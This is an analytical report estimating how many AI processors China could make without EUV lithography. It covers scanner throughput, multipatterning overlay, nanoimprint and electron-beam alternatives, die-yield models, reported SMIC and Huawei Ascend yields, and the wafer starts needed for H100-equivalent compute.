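The output of one scanner follows from a simple division:

wafers per month = exposures per day × 30 / exposures per wafer

ASML rates its NXT:2050i immersion scanner at 295 wafers an hour. Each pass counts as one wafer, so a wafer that needs 34 passes counts 34 times. At that rate, a machine running nonstop would make 7,080 passes a day. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports that the company's latest models have run more than 6,000 wafers a day, about 85% of the rated maximum. The high case below uses that figure.

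Breakdowns probably cause little of the lost time, since Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For EUV* describes 193 nm scanners as running without interruptions. The scanners more likely lose time to changing masks, waiting for wafers, exposing test wafers and repeating faulty exposures. Multipatterning requires more masks and tighter checks, so it should increase most of these losses.

SMIC may also fall short of the best results. Many of its scanners are older, and ASML says the NXT:2050i processes 400 to 500 more wafers a day than earlier models. Tom's Hardware reports that export rules also forbid ASML to raise the throughput of machines already in China by more than 1%. The low case assumes 3,500 exposures a day, about half the rated maximum.

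| Process without EUV | Case | Exposures per day | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per scanner per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm class | High | 6,000 | 34 | 5,300 |
| 7 nm class | Low | 3,500 | 60 | 1,750 |
| 5 nm class | High | 6,000 | 80 | 2,250 |
| 5 nm class | Low | 3,500 | 100 | 1,050 |

A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would need between 4 and 12 immersion scanners for a 7 nm-class process, and between 9 and 20 for a 5 nm-class one. That is a modest number for a national industry, so scanner time probably would not prevent a state from running several advanced fabs. SemiWiki's analyst similarly thinks that SMIC's newest scanners, of which he counts at least nine, have more than enough capacity for the hardest layers of its N+3 process.

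The averages somewhat understate the difficulty because they treat all scanners as interchangeable. A fab has to send its finest layers to its most accurate machines. If it has only a few of those, they can hold up the whole line while older scanners stand idle.

### Why finer patterns cost disproportionately more

Spacers protect a pattern from overlay error only along the edges they define. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) illustrates this with a line that has one edge defined by a spacer and the other drawn by a second mask. When the second mask shifts, only the edge it drew moves, which changes the width of the line.

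Cuts have the same weakness. The opening for a cut has to cover the whole width of one line without touching its neighbours, so each edge must fall inside a gap. If lines and gaps are equally wide and the edge is meant to land in the middle of the gap, it can miss by a quarter of the pitch in either direction. That is about 8 nm at N+3's tightest pitch and 6 nm at the 24 nm pitch in SMIC's patent application. Overlay error, pitch walk and variation in the size of the opening all have to fit within this margin.

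The scanners alone use up a good part of the allowed overlay error. ASML gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:2050i when a fab uses it with an EUV machine, and Tom's Hardware gives 1.3 nm for the newer NXT:2100i. Errors also accumulate between masks. If a fab aligns two masks separately to the same earlier layer, each with a typical error of 2 nm, the typical error between them is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nm.

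A fab can widen the margin by making alternate lines from different materials. An etch that removes only one material leaves the neighbouring lines intact, so the opening can overlap them. With equal lines and gaps, the margin grows from a quarter of the pitch to three quarters, or about 24 nm on N+3's M0. Each material needs its own set of cut masks, as SemiWiki explains, but larger openings can still reduce the total number of masks because the fab doesn't have to split the breaks among as many. SemiWiki estimates that M0 needs four exposures with this technique and five without it.

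Even with better cuts, the workload jumps at certain pitches as features shrink. Below a pitch of 76 nm a layer needs double patterning, and below 38 nm it needs SAQP. The M2 layer of N+3, at 40 nm, is just above the second threshold. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that on a denser successor M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm and M1 to 36 nm, so both would probably need SAQP. Shrinking the pitch by about a tenth or less would therefore make two more layers much harder to produce.

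Additional masks also create more ways for a layer to fail. Two masks require one alignment, four require up to six, and six require up to fifteen. As the pitch shrinks, the number of alignments rises and the permitted error falls. This is probably why the Shanghai group's main concerns at 5 nm were overlay and the dimensions of short features, with line cuts the most difficult part. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, considers 5 nm and even 3 nm possible in theory without EUV, but only with many cut masks, severe limits on design and high costs.

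Yield losses also compound with each exposure. If, for illustration, each exposure and its related steps leave 99.5% of the dies intact, 84% survive 34 exposures and 67% survive 80. Going from 34 exposures to 80 cuts the number of wafers per scanner by a factor of about 2.4. Because fewer dies survive on each wafer, the number of working dies per scanner falls by a factor of about 3.

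## Nanoimprint and electron-beam writing as production routes

Nanoimprint and electron-beam writing can both draw finer lines than an immersion scanner prints in one exposure, so either could in principle spare a fab the extra masks needed for multiple patterning. Commercial chipmakers use neither to make advanced processors in volume, because electron beams are too slow for them and nanoimprint causes too many defects. A state that ignores cost can make up for slow machines by buying more of them, but more machines won't solve every kind of defect.

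### How an imprint machine works

*Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, describes the cycle of Canon's machine. An inkjet head first deposits droplets of liquid resist according to the pattern. The machine then lowers a quartz template with the pattern cut into its surface. Gas pressure bows the template by about 10 microns, so that its centre touches first and pushes excess resist outwards. The resist flows into the grooves, the machine nudges the template into alignment, and a flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist. The template lifts off, and the machine moves on to the next 26 by 33 mm field.

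Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds, and a wafer needs roughly 100 of them. With 10% added for handling, a wafer takes about 2.4 minutes, so one station processes about 25 an hour. Canon combines four stations to reach 100 wafers an hour, about a third of the rated speed of an immersion scanner.

The template is harder to make than a photomask because it carries the pattern at its final size, whereas a scanner shrinks the photomask's image fourfold. Koch and Patel estimate that the finest features on a template for advanced chips would measure about 20 nm, compared with 40 nm on a photomask. An electron-beam machine needs at least eight hours to write one modern mask pattern. Template makers therefore write a single master, imprint copies of it, and use those copies to imprint the working templates used in the fab.

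### Canon's figures and its customers' experience

Canon's product page for its nanoimprint machine, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists a minimum line width of 14 nm and an overlay error of at most 4 nm. The company has reported smaller overlay errors in tests. *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, 2018) reports 3.4 nm between imprinted layers and layers made on another machine, at up to 90 wafers an hour. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a talk for Canon's American subsidiary, reports an average of 2.4 nm against layers printed by immersion lithography. The best wafer had an error of 2.2 nm, although the worst single point was 6.3 nm out of place.

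Whether this is accurate enough depends on the chip. Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, allow an overlay error of 15% to 20% of the half pitch on critical layers of DRAM. The same rule would allow 2.4 to 3.3 nm on the finest wires of SMIC's N+3. Canon's test average just meets that limit, but its 4 nm specification does not. Koch and Patel consider the overlay error about four times too large, but they are comparing the machine with EUV, so their verdict applies more clearly to the leading nodes than to a 7 nm-class process.

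Defects are a more serious problem. Over five months, Resnick's team never measured more than 0.03 random defects per square centimetre on a test pattern of lines between 20 and 30 nm wide. He calls this good enough for mass production of 3D NAND, a type of storage memory. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* explains that memory is the easier product because its structures repeat, so a designer can include spares, while any flaw in a processor's irregular circuits may be fatal.

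Canon and its customers also disagree about how long a template lasts. Hamaya and colleagues reported 125 lots and Resnick gives 80, which are 3,125 and 2,000 wafers at the normal 25 wafers per lot. Koch and Patel, reporting what customers who tried the machine said, put the actual life at about 50 wafers. The memory makers Kioxia and Micron would gain from a cheaper alternative to EUV, but they have repeatedly complained at conferences about defects and the cost and life of templates.

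Few of these machines have left Canon. Canon's *Nanoimprint opens a new door to the future of digital society* describes the company's early trials at a Toshiba memory plant. In September 2024 Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium that planned to use it for development and prototypes (Canon, 2024). *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (Van Gerven, 2024) calls this the first official sale. No contract chipmaker has committed to imprint for high-volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps*. Dai Nippon Printing made the template in that article, using double patterning on the template itself to form its 10 nm lines. The company claims only that the template can replace part of the EUV work (DNP, 2025).

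A Chinese buyer might still obtain a Canon machine. Koch and Patel say the machine falls under American export controls and probably under Japanese ones, but that Japan does not prohibit re-export from a third country. They think SMIC or a Huawei affiliate might reasonably try it for lack of anything better.

### Chinese imprint machines

The Hangzhou company Prinano delivered its first field-by-field imprint machine, the PL-SR, to a Chinese customer on 1 August 2025, according to EEFocus' *比肩光刻机* (2025). Prinano claims line widths below 10 nm, but EEFocus describes the machine's process work below 20 nm as preliminary, and Prinano has not published an overlay figure. The company has completed initial tests for memory, small displays, optical chips and packaging. Tom's Hardware notes that the list does not include processors.

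In June 2026 Prinano said it had validated mass production of optical chips with a different machine, the PL-AS, which presses a whole 200 mm wafer at once. Its alignment can be tuned to below 100 nm, according to TrendForce's *China's Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026). That may suit optical chips, but it is about forty times looser than the average in Canon's tests. TrendForce also reports that Prinano does not intend to compete in AI chips. China could have a better machine that has not been publicized, but nothing on record suggests that it is close to imprinting AI processors.

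### Why a single electron beam is slow

An electron-beam machine works from a data file, so it has no template to wear out. The drawback is that one beam has to supply all the charge the resist needs:

write time = dose × pattern area / beam current

The dose is the charge that each square centimetre of resist requires. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². With a dose of 30 microcoulombs per cm² and a beam current of 1 nanoampere, writing one layer that covers half the wafer takes 10.6 million seconds, or about four months.

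Engineers can speed up electron-beam writing by increasing the current, but electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam is harder to focus. They can also use a more sensitive resist, which needs a lower dose, but then fewer electrons reach each feature and the pattern is less reliable. The best way to gain speed is to divide the current among many weak beams that write at the same time.

### Machines with many beams

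The Dutch company Mapper took this idea furthest for patterning wafers. Its FLX-1200 had 65,000 beams and could pattern one wafer an hour at the 28 nm node, according to *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019). The beams switch on and off as they sweep across the whole wafer. At the dose in the example, this speed requires a total beam current of about 6 microamperes, or only 0.09 nanoamperes per beam.

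The machine may be slower in practice than its rated speed. In one test, a prototype took almost an hour to expose 100 small squares totaling 25 cm², less than 4% of a wafer. The overlay error was 25 nm, about ten times Canon's.

ASML decided around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough, according to Bits&Chips. Mapper disputed this for years, but once EUV began to succeed, Mapper marketed its machine for chips that each carry a unique pattern, mainly for security. ASML's chief executive estimated that market at "one tool a year at most". Mapper went bankrupt in December 2018, according to a post on Habr, and ASML agreed to buy its intellectual property a month later (ASML, 2019).

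Parallel beams did succeed in mask-making, where leading shops use machines from IMS Nanofabrication of Austria. Resnick reports that an eight-year-old IMS model placed features on a Canon master template to within about 1 nm. But these machines are slow by fab standards. The patterned area of a full-size photomask is about 137 cm², so if a mask takes eight hours, a wafer would take at least 41 hours at the same rate.

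The American company Multibeam (2026) sells an electron-beam machine that writes patterns on wafers. In July it announced an order from a Taiwanese university, which will use the machine mostly for research on advanced packaging after delivery in 2027. Semiconductor Digest reports that Multibeam claims more than 100 times the throughput of conventional electron-beam systems. Even if the single beam in the example were 100 times faster, it would still need more than a day per layer. Lapedus writes in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that chipmakers do not use electron-beam lithography for mainstream chips in high volume.

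China's best-known electron-beam machine, Zhejiang University's Xizhi, is further from mass production. It writes lines 8 nm wide with an accuracy of 0.6 nm, according to EHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025). *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (Chen, 2025) describes it as a commercial product that had entered application testing and was meant mainly for quantum chips. It writes point by point, which can take hours, according to Wccftech's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine, Not Comparable to ASML's High-NA EUV*. Such a machine is useful for making prototypes, but its accuracy is weak evidence of how many chips it could produce.

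### Equipping a fab for 10,000 wafers a month

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and replaces multipatterning on ten critical layers would need 100,000 passes a month. A machine that works 70% of the time runs for 504 hours in a 30-day month.

| Machine | Wafers per hour | Passes per month | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon imprint, four stations | 100 | 50,400 | 2 |
| Slower imprint machine | 10 | 5,040 | 20 |
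| Mapper FLX-1200 | 1 | 504 | about 200 |
| Single electron beam, 1 nanoampere | 0.0003 | 0.17 | nearly 600,000 |

Two Canon machines would be easy to obtain if exports were unrestricted. Van Gerven reports that Canon hopes to sell 10 to 20 a year within three to five years. Each pair of stations takes up about 18 m², so the two machines, with four pairs between them, would fit into 72 m² plus room for access. The slower machine in the table is hypothetical, and its speed is at the bottom of the range that Tom's Hardware expects for fine imprinting. China could plausibly build 20 of these over a few years, since they need no complex projection lenses.

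The fab would also use up 50 templates a month at Canon's figure of 2,000 wafers per template, or 2,000 a month at the customers' figure of 50. Canon's target for its template-copying machine is four templates an hour, and at that rate one machine could make even the 2,000.

Two hundred electron-beam machines would be a much larger order, but still a conceivable one. ASML installs about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and Canon expects to sell 227 lithography machines of all kinds in 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Canon to Boost Lithography Equipment Production in 2027*. If each machine needed 36 m² including access, all 200 would occupy 7,200 m², about the size of a football pitch, and would fit in a large fab. But no company has such a machine in series production, so China would have to develop one first.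 Single-beam machines are not feasible at any budget.

A fab could use fewer electron-beam machines by reserving them for cuts and making the lines with immersion scanners and spacers. Cutting the four lowest metal layers would take 40,000 passes a month, or about 80 Mapper machines. On N+3, those cuts take 10 or 11 immersion exposures per wafer, which a single scanner could handle. The 80 machines would therefore free about one immersion scanner, and the fab would gain mainly from having fewer masks to align.

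### Problems that more machines do not solve

Overlay, the alignment of each layer with the one beneath it, is the clearest example of a problem that more machines cannot solve. If every machine misplaces its pattern by 25 nm, running 200 of them only produces more bad wafers. Better alignment requires a better machine design. Koch and Patel note that ASML's scanners measure one wafer while exposing another, and read ten times as many alignment marks as Canon's machine, which reads marks only at the corners of each field. They think Canon could fix this, though perhaps only with major changes to the machine.

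Electron scattering also affects every machine of the same design equally. Electrons spread in the resist, and some bounce back off the silicon, partly exposing neighbouring features. Software can compensate by lowering the dose in densely patterned areas, but it can't restore all the contrast between exposed and unexposed resist.

A state could reduce the effect of shot noise, the random variation in the number of electrons that arrive, by paying for more machines. At 30 microcoulombs per cm², a square of 10 by 10 nm receives about 187 electrons on average, with a typical variation of 14, or 7%. A chip has billions of features, so some will receive far too few. Quadrupling the dose halves the relative variation. If the dose sets the writing speed, this also makes writing four times slower, so the fab needs 800 machines instead of 200 to maintain its output.

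The state could also partly offset imprint defects by paying to start many more wafers. At Resnick's highest defect reading, ten imprinted layers would leave an average of 2.4 random defects on a large, 8 cm² AI die. If every defect were fatal, about 9% of the dies would still work.

Damage to the template is worse because the machine copies it onto every field. If a die fills the whole field, one fatal flaw in the template ruins every die it prints. Canon appears to retire a template once it has added 0.1 defects per cm², or nearly one per field. If the damage builds up steadily, ten layers printed from such templates would carry an average of about four repeated defects per field. Retiring the templates after 50 wafers would cut the average to about 0.1, so the short template life that customers report may partly reflect stricter standards.

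Replacing templates often helps only if the new ones are good, and the fab has no quick way to check them. Resnick says that electron-beam inspection is too slow, optical inspection is too coarse, and repair of the finest patterns is largely untested. According to Koch and Patel, inspecting a template takes about as long as the template lasts in use, so each four-station machine would need four inspection machines. They calculate that equipping one modern fab would take roughly a year's world output of inspection machines. The fab could instead inspect the master and a sample of the copies, but finding the right sampling rate would take months or years of trials.

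## How many large AI dies survive a poor process

The number of AI processors that a state can make with multipatterning depends heavily on the share of dies that work. AI dies are more likely to be defective than most because they are large. A process that spoils three in ten phone chips can spoil nearly nine in ten of the largest AI dies.

### From defects to working dies

If fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them all follows from the Poisson distribution:

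Y = e^(−A·D)

Y is the die yield, A is the die's area in cm², and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per cm². Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 50% on one die yields 25% on a die twice the size. Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of these chips work, the defect density is about 0.26, and an 800 mm² die from the same process would yield about 12%.

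Real defects tend to cluster, for instance where a scratch crosses several dies. For a given number of defects, clustering helps the manufacturer, because a second defect on a ruined die does no further harm. Engineers often allow for this with the negative binomial formula:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering, and a very high one gives the Poisson result again.

The number of dies on a wafer also depends on their size, since rectangles do not fill a circle. A common approximation, with the wafer's diameter d in mm and A now in mm², is

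N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The table applies these formulas to a 300 mm wafer. The first yield in each cell is the Poisson result, and the one in brackets is for clustered defects with an α of 2.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at D = 0.14 | Yield at D = 0.25 | Yield at D = 0.5 |
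|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 459 | 83% (83%) | 71% (73%) | 50% (55%) |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 57% (61%) | 37% (44%) | 14% (25%) |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 39% (47%) | 19% (30%) | 4% (14%) |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 33% (41%) | 14% (25%) | 2% (11%) |

At 0.25 defects per cm², the Poisson formula gives 326 working phone chips per wafer but only 9 working dies of 800 mm². At 0.5, it gives about one such die, while a formula that assumes defects cluster gives seven. Forecasts for large dies on a very bad process are therefore highly uncertain, even when the defect density is known.

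### What SMIC's yields have been

SMIC does not publish its yields, and the reported figures conflict. In mid-2024, Saxena's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 20%. That November, Reuters gave the same figure for the newer 910C, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024). But Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites a reported yield of 50% for the 910B.

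In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled within about a year to "close to 40 per cent", as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal to NVIDIA H100*. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield. If so, Huawei had previously been making AI chips at a loss, as a producer that ignores cost would.

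*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 paper from CSIS, which also published Harithas, cites industry sources who disputed the 40%. They said about 16 of the 80 dies on a 910B wafer were fully functional, a yield of 20%. Morgan Stanley later expected a 30% yield by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

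Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) gave the most optimistic early estimate in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. They put the defect density of SMIC's N+2 process at about 0.14, but call the figure hearsay. As indirect evidence, they add that the transistors look clean under a microscope. They also note that Huawei's phones vary little in performance, which suggests that SMIC did not have to relax its tests to pass enough chips. Both observations come from chips that passed, so they are weak evidence about how many failed.

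The next table converts these claims into a common measure, using the Poisson formula and a 665 mm² die.

| Claim | Yield | Implied defect density | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | 39% (calculated) | 0.14 | 32 |
| Reuters on the 910B, November 2024 | 50% | 0.10 | 40 |
| Reuters on the 910C, November 2024 | 20% | 0.24 | 16 |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | 40% | 0.14 | 32 |
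| CSIS, early 2025 | 20% | 0.24 | 16 |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for end of 2025 | 30% | 0.18 | 24 |

Die size explains some of the differences between the yield estimates, but only those between phone chips and AI chips. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on phone processors at 50% to 70%, and a Nomura analyst had earlier estimated about 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. If defects cluster, a process that yields 20% on a 665 mm² AI die would yield about 64% on a 137 mm² phone chip, so the two CSIS figures are compatible. A 40% yield on the AI die would imply about 80% on the phone chip, which is above CSIS's range.

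Reuters gave yields of 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C. Die size does not explain the difference, because the 910C consists of two 910B dies. The 20% might refer to finished packages. If half of the dies worked, Huawei paired them without testing, and 75% of packages survived assembly, about 19% of 910Cs would work. But manufacturers normally test dies before packaging them, and CSIS gives 20% for the die alone.

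The dates of the estimates explain a little more of the disagreement. A rise in yield from 20% in early 2024 to 40% a year later would fit the Financial Times and the mid-2024 reports. It would not fit CSIS, whose sources rejected the 40% figure soon after it appeared, or Morgan Stanley's lower forecast for the end of the year. It also does not explain how SMIC could have had a defect density of 0.14 in 2023.

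The most promising explanation is that the estimates use different definitions of a working chip. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times' sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. If 20% of dies have no defects, the Poisson distribution implies that another 32% have exactly one, so SMIC could reach 40% if a little over 60% of those were still usable. The 2023 figure also leaves out parametric yield, the share of defect-free dies that are fast and efficient enough. If only half of them met that standard, a yield of 39% would fall to about 20%.

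The best reading of the reports is therefore that about 20% of dies worked fully and perhaps 40% were usable in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubts the 20% figure because production at that yield would make no financial sense, but that matters little to a subsidised producer. Many 910Cs contained dies from TSMC, so any yield measured on finished 910Cs might partly reflect TSMC's process.

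These figures are all for N+2. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, which probably started with a higher defect density because of its quadruple patterning. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that TechInsights warned of yield problems on N+3. It adds that the yield of the metal layers can collapse once alignment errors exceed what the design tolerates. Such a failure would affect most dies at once, and neither yield formula would describe it.

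### Smaller dies and the cost of joining them

Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 mm² each with two of about 400 mm² each in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, as Huawei was becoming more dependent on SMIC. At a defect density of 0.25, a wafer gives 53 working dies of the smaller size, compared with 15 of the larger, which doubles the total area of working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise expects that smaller dies and advanced packaging would give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields and large volumes.

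Each 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C. Unless the circuits improve enough to compensate, Huawei needs more packages, and more connections between them, to provide the same computing power.

Huawei could instead keep the total area and divide it among more dies, but the links between dies take up space. Wires within a die are short and dense, while signals that leave it need driver circuits along the edge. On a 400 mm² square die, a strip of these circuits 2 mm deep along one side would occupy 10% of the area. A 200 mm² die with such strips on two sides would lose about a quarter of its area to them. Each further division saves less because the edge circuits take up a larger share of each die.

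The links also use energy, but little compared with the hundreds of watts that an AI accelerator draws. At 0.5 picojoules per bit, a plausible value for neighbouring dies, a link carrying 4 terabytes a second uses 16 watts.

Packaging causes larger losses, since a failed package can waste dies that worked. CSIS reports that roughly 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. Even a reliable process can produce many failed packages when each one has many parts. If a package holds two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and the plant attaches each part successfully 97% of the time, only 74% of packages work.

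Splitting a die reduces the number of working processors if the packaging yield is too low. Suppose a designer divides an 800 mm² processor into two 440 mm² dies, each including 10% extra area for the links between them. The table compares the number of working processors per wafer for the two designs, before any loss from joining the dies. The last column gives the share of pairs that must survive joining for the split design to match the single die.

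| Defect density | Undivided processors | Pairs of smaller dies | Break-even joining yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 37 | 47 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 21 | 35 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 21 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7 | 17% |

Patel and colleagues put the defect density of TSMC's mature N5 and N6 processes at about 0.07 in 2023. At that level, a joining yield of 75% would make splitting the processor counterproductive. At SMIC's likely defect densities, splitting still helps considerably, so Huawei has more to gain from chiplets than a company with access to TSMC, even if its packaging is worse. The comparison also somewhat understates the benefit of chiplets, because CSIS's 75% includes losses from attaching memory, which an undivided processor would have too.

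### Spare cores and partly defective chips

An AI processor consists largely of identical cores, so a designer can include a few more than the chip needs. After testing, the manufacturer switches off the faulty ones. Nvidia does this by blowing small electrical fuses on the chip, according to CSIS. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, only about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects, but it could often still sell a defective die.

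Tolerating a few defective cores can raise the yield greatly. Suppose a 665 mm² die has 32 cores that fill 80% of its area, and only 30 have to work. At a defect density of 0.25 per cm², the yield rises from 19% to 62%. At 0.5 it rises from 4% to 27%. Every die loses two cores, about 6% of its computing power, because the manufacturer also disables working spares to make all the chips alike.

The published yields may already include this gain. CSIS counts a die as fully functional if its defects do not affect performance, which may include dies rescued by spare cores. If it does, a defect density of nearly 0.6 would produce the reported 20% yield in the example, compared with the 0.24 calculated without spares. That density would also imply a phone-chip yield of about 45%, slightly below CSIS's range, so the true density is probably lower. Adding the full benefit of spares to the reported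 20% could still count the same dies twice.

At a defect density slightly above 0.5, more than half of dies have at least three faulty cores, so two spares are no longer enough. Without any spares, the yield at that density would be about 3%. A designer can add more spares, but they don't protect the other 20% of the die, which contains shared circuits such as the memory controllers. In the example, defects in that area alone ruin half of all dies at a density of 0.52.

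Manufacturers can also sell a die with too many faulty cores as a slower product. This works for Nvidia, but CSIS reports low demand for degraded chips from Huawei. A state could create demand by assigning them to universities or to services that run trained AI models. They are less useful for training a large model, because chips working in step have to wait for the slowest one. An operator can avoid much of this delay by grouping chips of similar speed, but this makes planning more complicated.

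Selling slower chips doesn't make up for a poor process when something else is scarcer than logic dies. A processor with half its cores disabled still needs a package, a place in a server and usually a full set of memory. If memory limits output, each half-speed die takes memory that a full-speed one could have used. The state should then package its best dies first and use degraded ones only if memory is left over. Degraded dies stop helping once the fab makes enough fully working dies to use up the memory supply, and the yield at which that happens varies.

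### How production raises yield

Engineers lower the defect density by tracing failures to particular machines and steps, and each new batch of wafers gives them more to examine. CSIS therefore treats low production as both a cause and a result of low yield. SMIC also had too little inspection and measuring equipment, which made faults harder to find. By early 2025 it had obtained more from other Chinese fabs that were not using theirs, according to CSIS's sources.

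Large dies gain the most yield as a fab learns to reduce defects. If a fab cuts its defect density from 0.5 to 0.25 defects per cm², the yield of a 137 mm² phone chip rises by a factor of 1.4, while the yield of a 665 mm² AI die rises by a factor of 5. A further cut to 0.14 would double the AI die's yield.

A commercial fab usually starts with small chips, which bring in money while the process improves. Patel and colleagues compare Huawei's role at SMIC to Apple's at TSMC, where Apple's phone processors help each new process mature. In 2023 they predicted that SMIC could make large AI dies within two years. It did, but in 2025 they still described its yields on those dies as poor, and reported that SMIC used most of its advanced capacity for phone chips because they made better business sense. A producer that ignores cost could shift to AI dies earlier and gain experience with the product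 it wants, but it would miss the chance to learn much about the same process from making phone chips.

Sources disagree about how far yields can rise without EUV. CSIS doubts that SMIC will match TSMC's best 7 nm yields because TSMC used EUV to reach them. But TSMC's original 7 nm process used immersion scanners, and Patel and colleagues say that it ran at very high yield on more than 100,000 wafers a month. Nvidia's 41.5% yield came from that process. Its main AI die, the A100, measured 826 mm², so that yield implies about 0.11 defects per cm². At that density, about half of SMIC's 665 mm² dies would be free of defects. Huawei's target of 60% would require about 0.08 defects per cm², close to the density of TSMC's mature processes, unless the target includes repaired or degraded dies.

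The precedent is good evidence for N+2, which resembles TSMC's original process. It is weaker evidence for N+3, and each later process will bring new faults to trace. The state is also spreading production. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker. Hua Hong can start from SMIC's recipes, but it still has to find the faults in its own machines, so its first AI dies will probably yield less than SMIC's.

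## How many wafers frontier-scale compute needs, and how many China makes

Huawei's main AI processor of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² and does roughly half as much arithmetic as an H100. At that size and performance, making one million H100-equivalents a year would take about 5,000 wafer starts a month if SMIC's defect density is as low as analysts' more optimistic estimates, and more than 20,000 if it is high. Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can start range from under 20,000 a month to about 50,000, so defect density matters about as much as fab capacity.

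### From H100-equivalents to wafers

The calculation is

wafer starts per month = H × n / (12 × h × G × P)

H is the number of H100-equivalents wanted in a year. One package contains n dies and provides h H100-equivalents. G is the number of working dies per wafer, and P is the share of packages that work.

Epoch AI lists the 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so h is about 0.5. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm². At a defect density of 0.14 per cm², 57% of them, or 82, have no fatal defect. With two dies per package, that is enough for 41 packages, or about 20 H100-equivalents. If every package worked, making one million H100-equivalents a year would take about 4,100 wafer starts a month. Matching the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 would take about 94,000 a month.

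Packaging losses raise both numbers. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910 series, producing one million H100-equivalents a year takes 5,100 wafer starts a month, and producing Nvidia's output takes 117,000. The next table shows the same calculation for processes with more defects.

| Per wafer | D = 0.14 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies of 400 mm² | 143 | 143 | 143 |
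| Working dies | 82 | 53 | 19 |
| Pairs of working dies | 41 | 26 | 10 |
| H100-equivalents before packaging losses | 20.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents after packaging losses | 16.3 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

Since 0.14 is an estimate for N+2 and the 950 uses N+3, the middle column may be more accurate. The last column is also the most sensitive to whether defects cluster. If they do, a wafer at 0.5 defects per cm² yields about 7 H100-equivalents after packaging, almost twice as many as the table gives.

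The 950 provides more compute per wafer than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents. At 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer of the larger 910C dies gives about 12.5 H100-equivalents before packaging losses, compared with 20.4 for the 950. The 950 loses this advantage if its process, N+3, has more than about 0.26 defects per cm² while the 910C's process, N+2, has 0.14.

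Huawei's next chips may not greatly reduce the number of wafers needed for a given amount of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the Ascend 960 at 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice the speed of the 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the 960 on N+3 as well and to get most of the improvement from larger dies or more dies per package. If a package doubles its speed by using four dies instead of two, it needs as many wafers per H100-equivalent as before. Getting more compute from each wafer would require a better circuit design or a denser process.

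### Whether a 5 nm-class process would help

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor to N+3, which they call N+4, could fit 137.8 million transistors into a square millimetre, up from 113.4 million for N+3. That would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. If computing power rises in line with the number of transistors, the same 400 mm² dies would give about 0.6 H100-equivalents per package. Making one million H100-equivalents a year would then take 4,200 wafer starts a month at 0.14 defects per cm², instead of 5,100.

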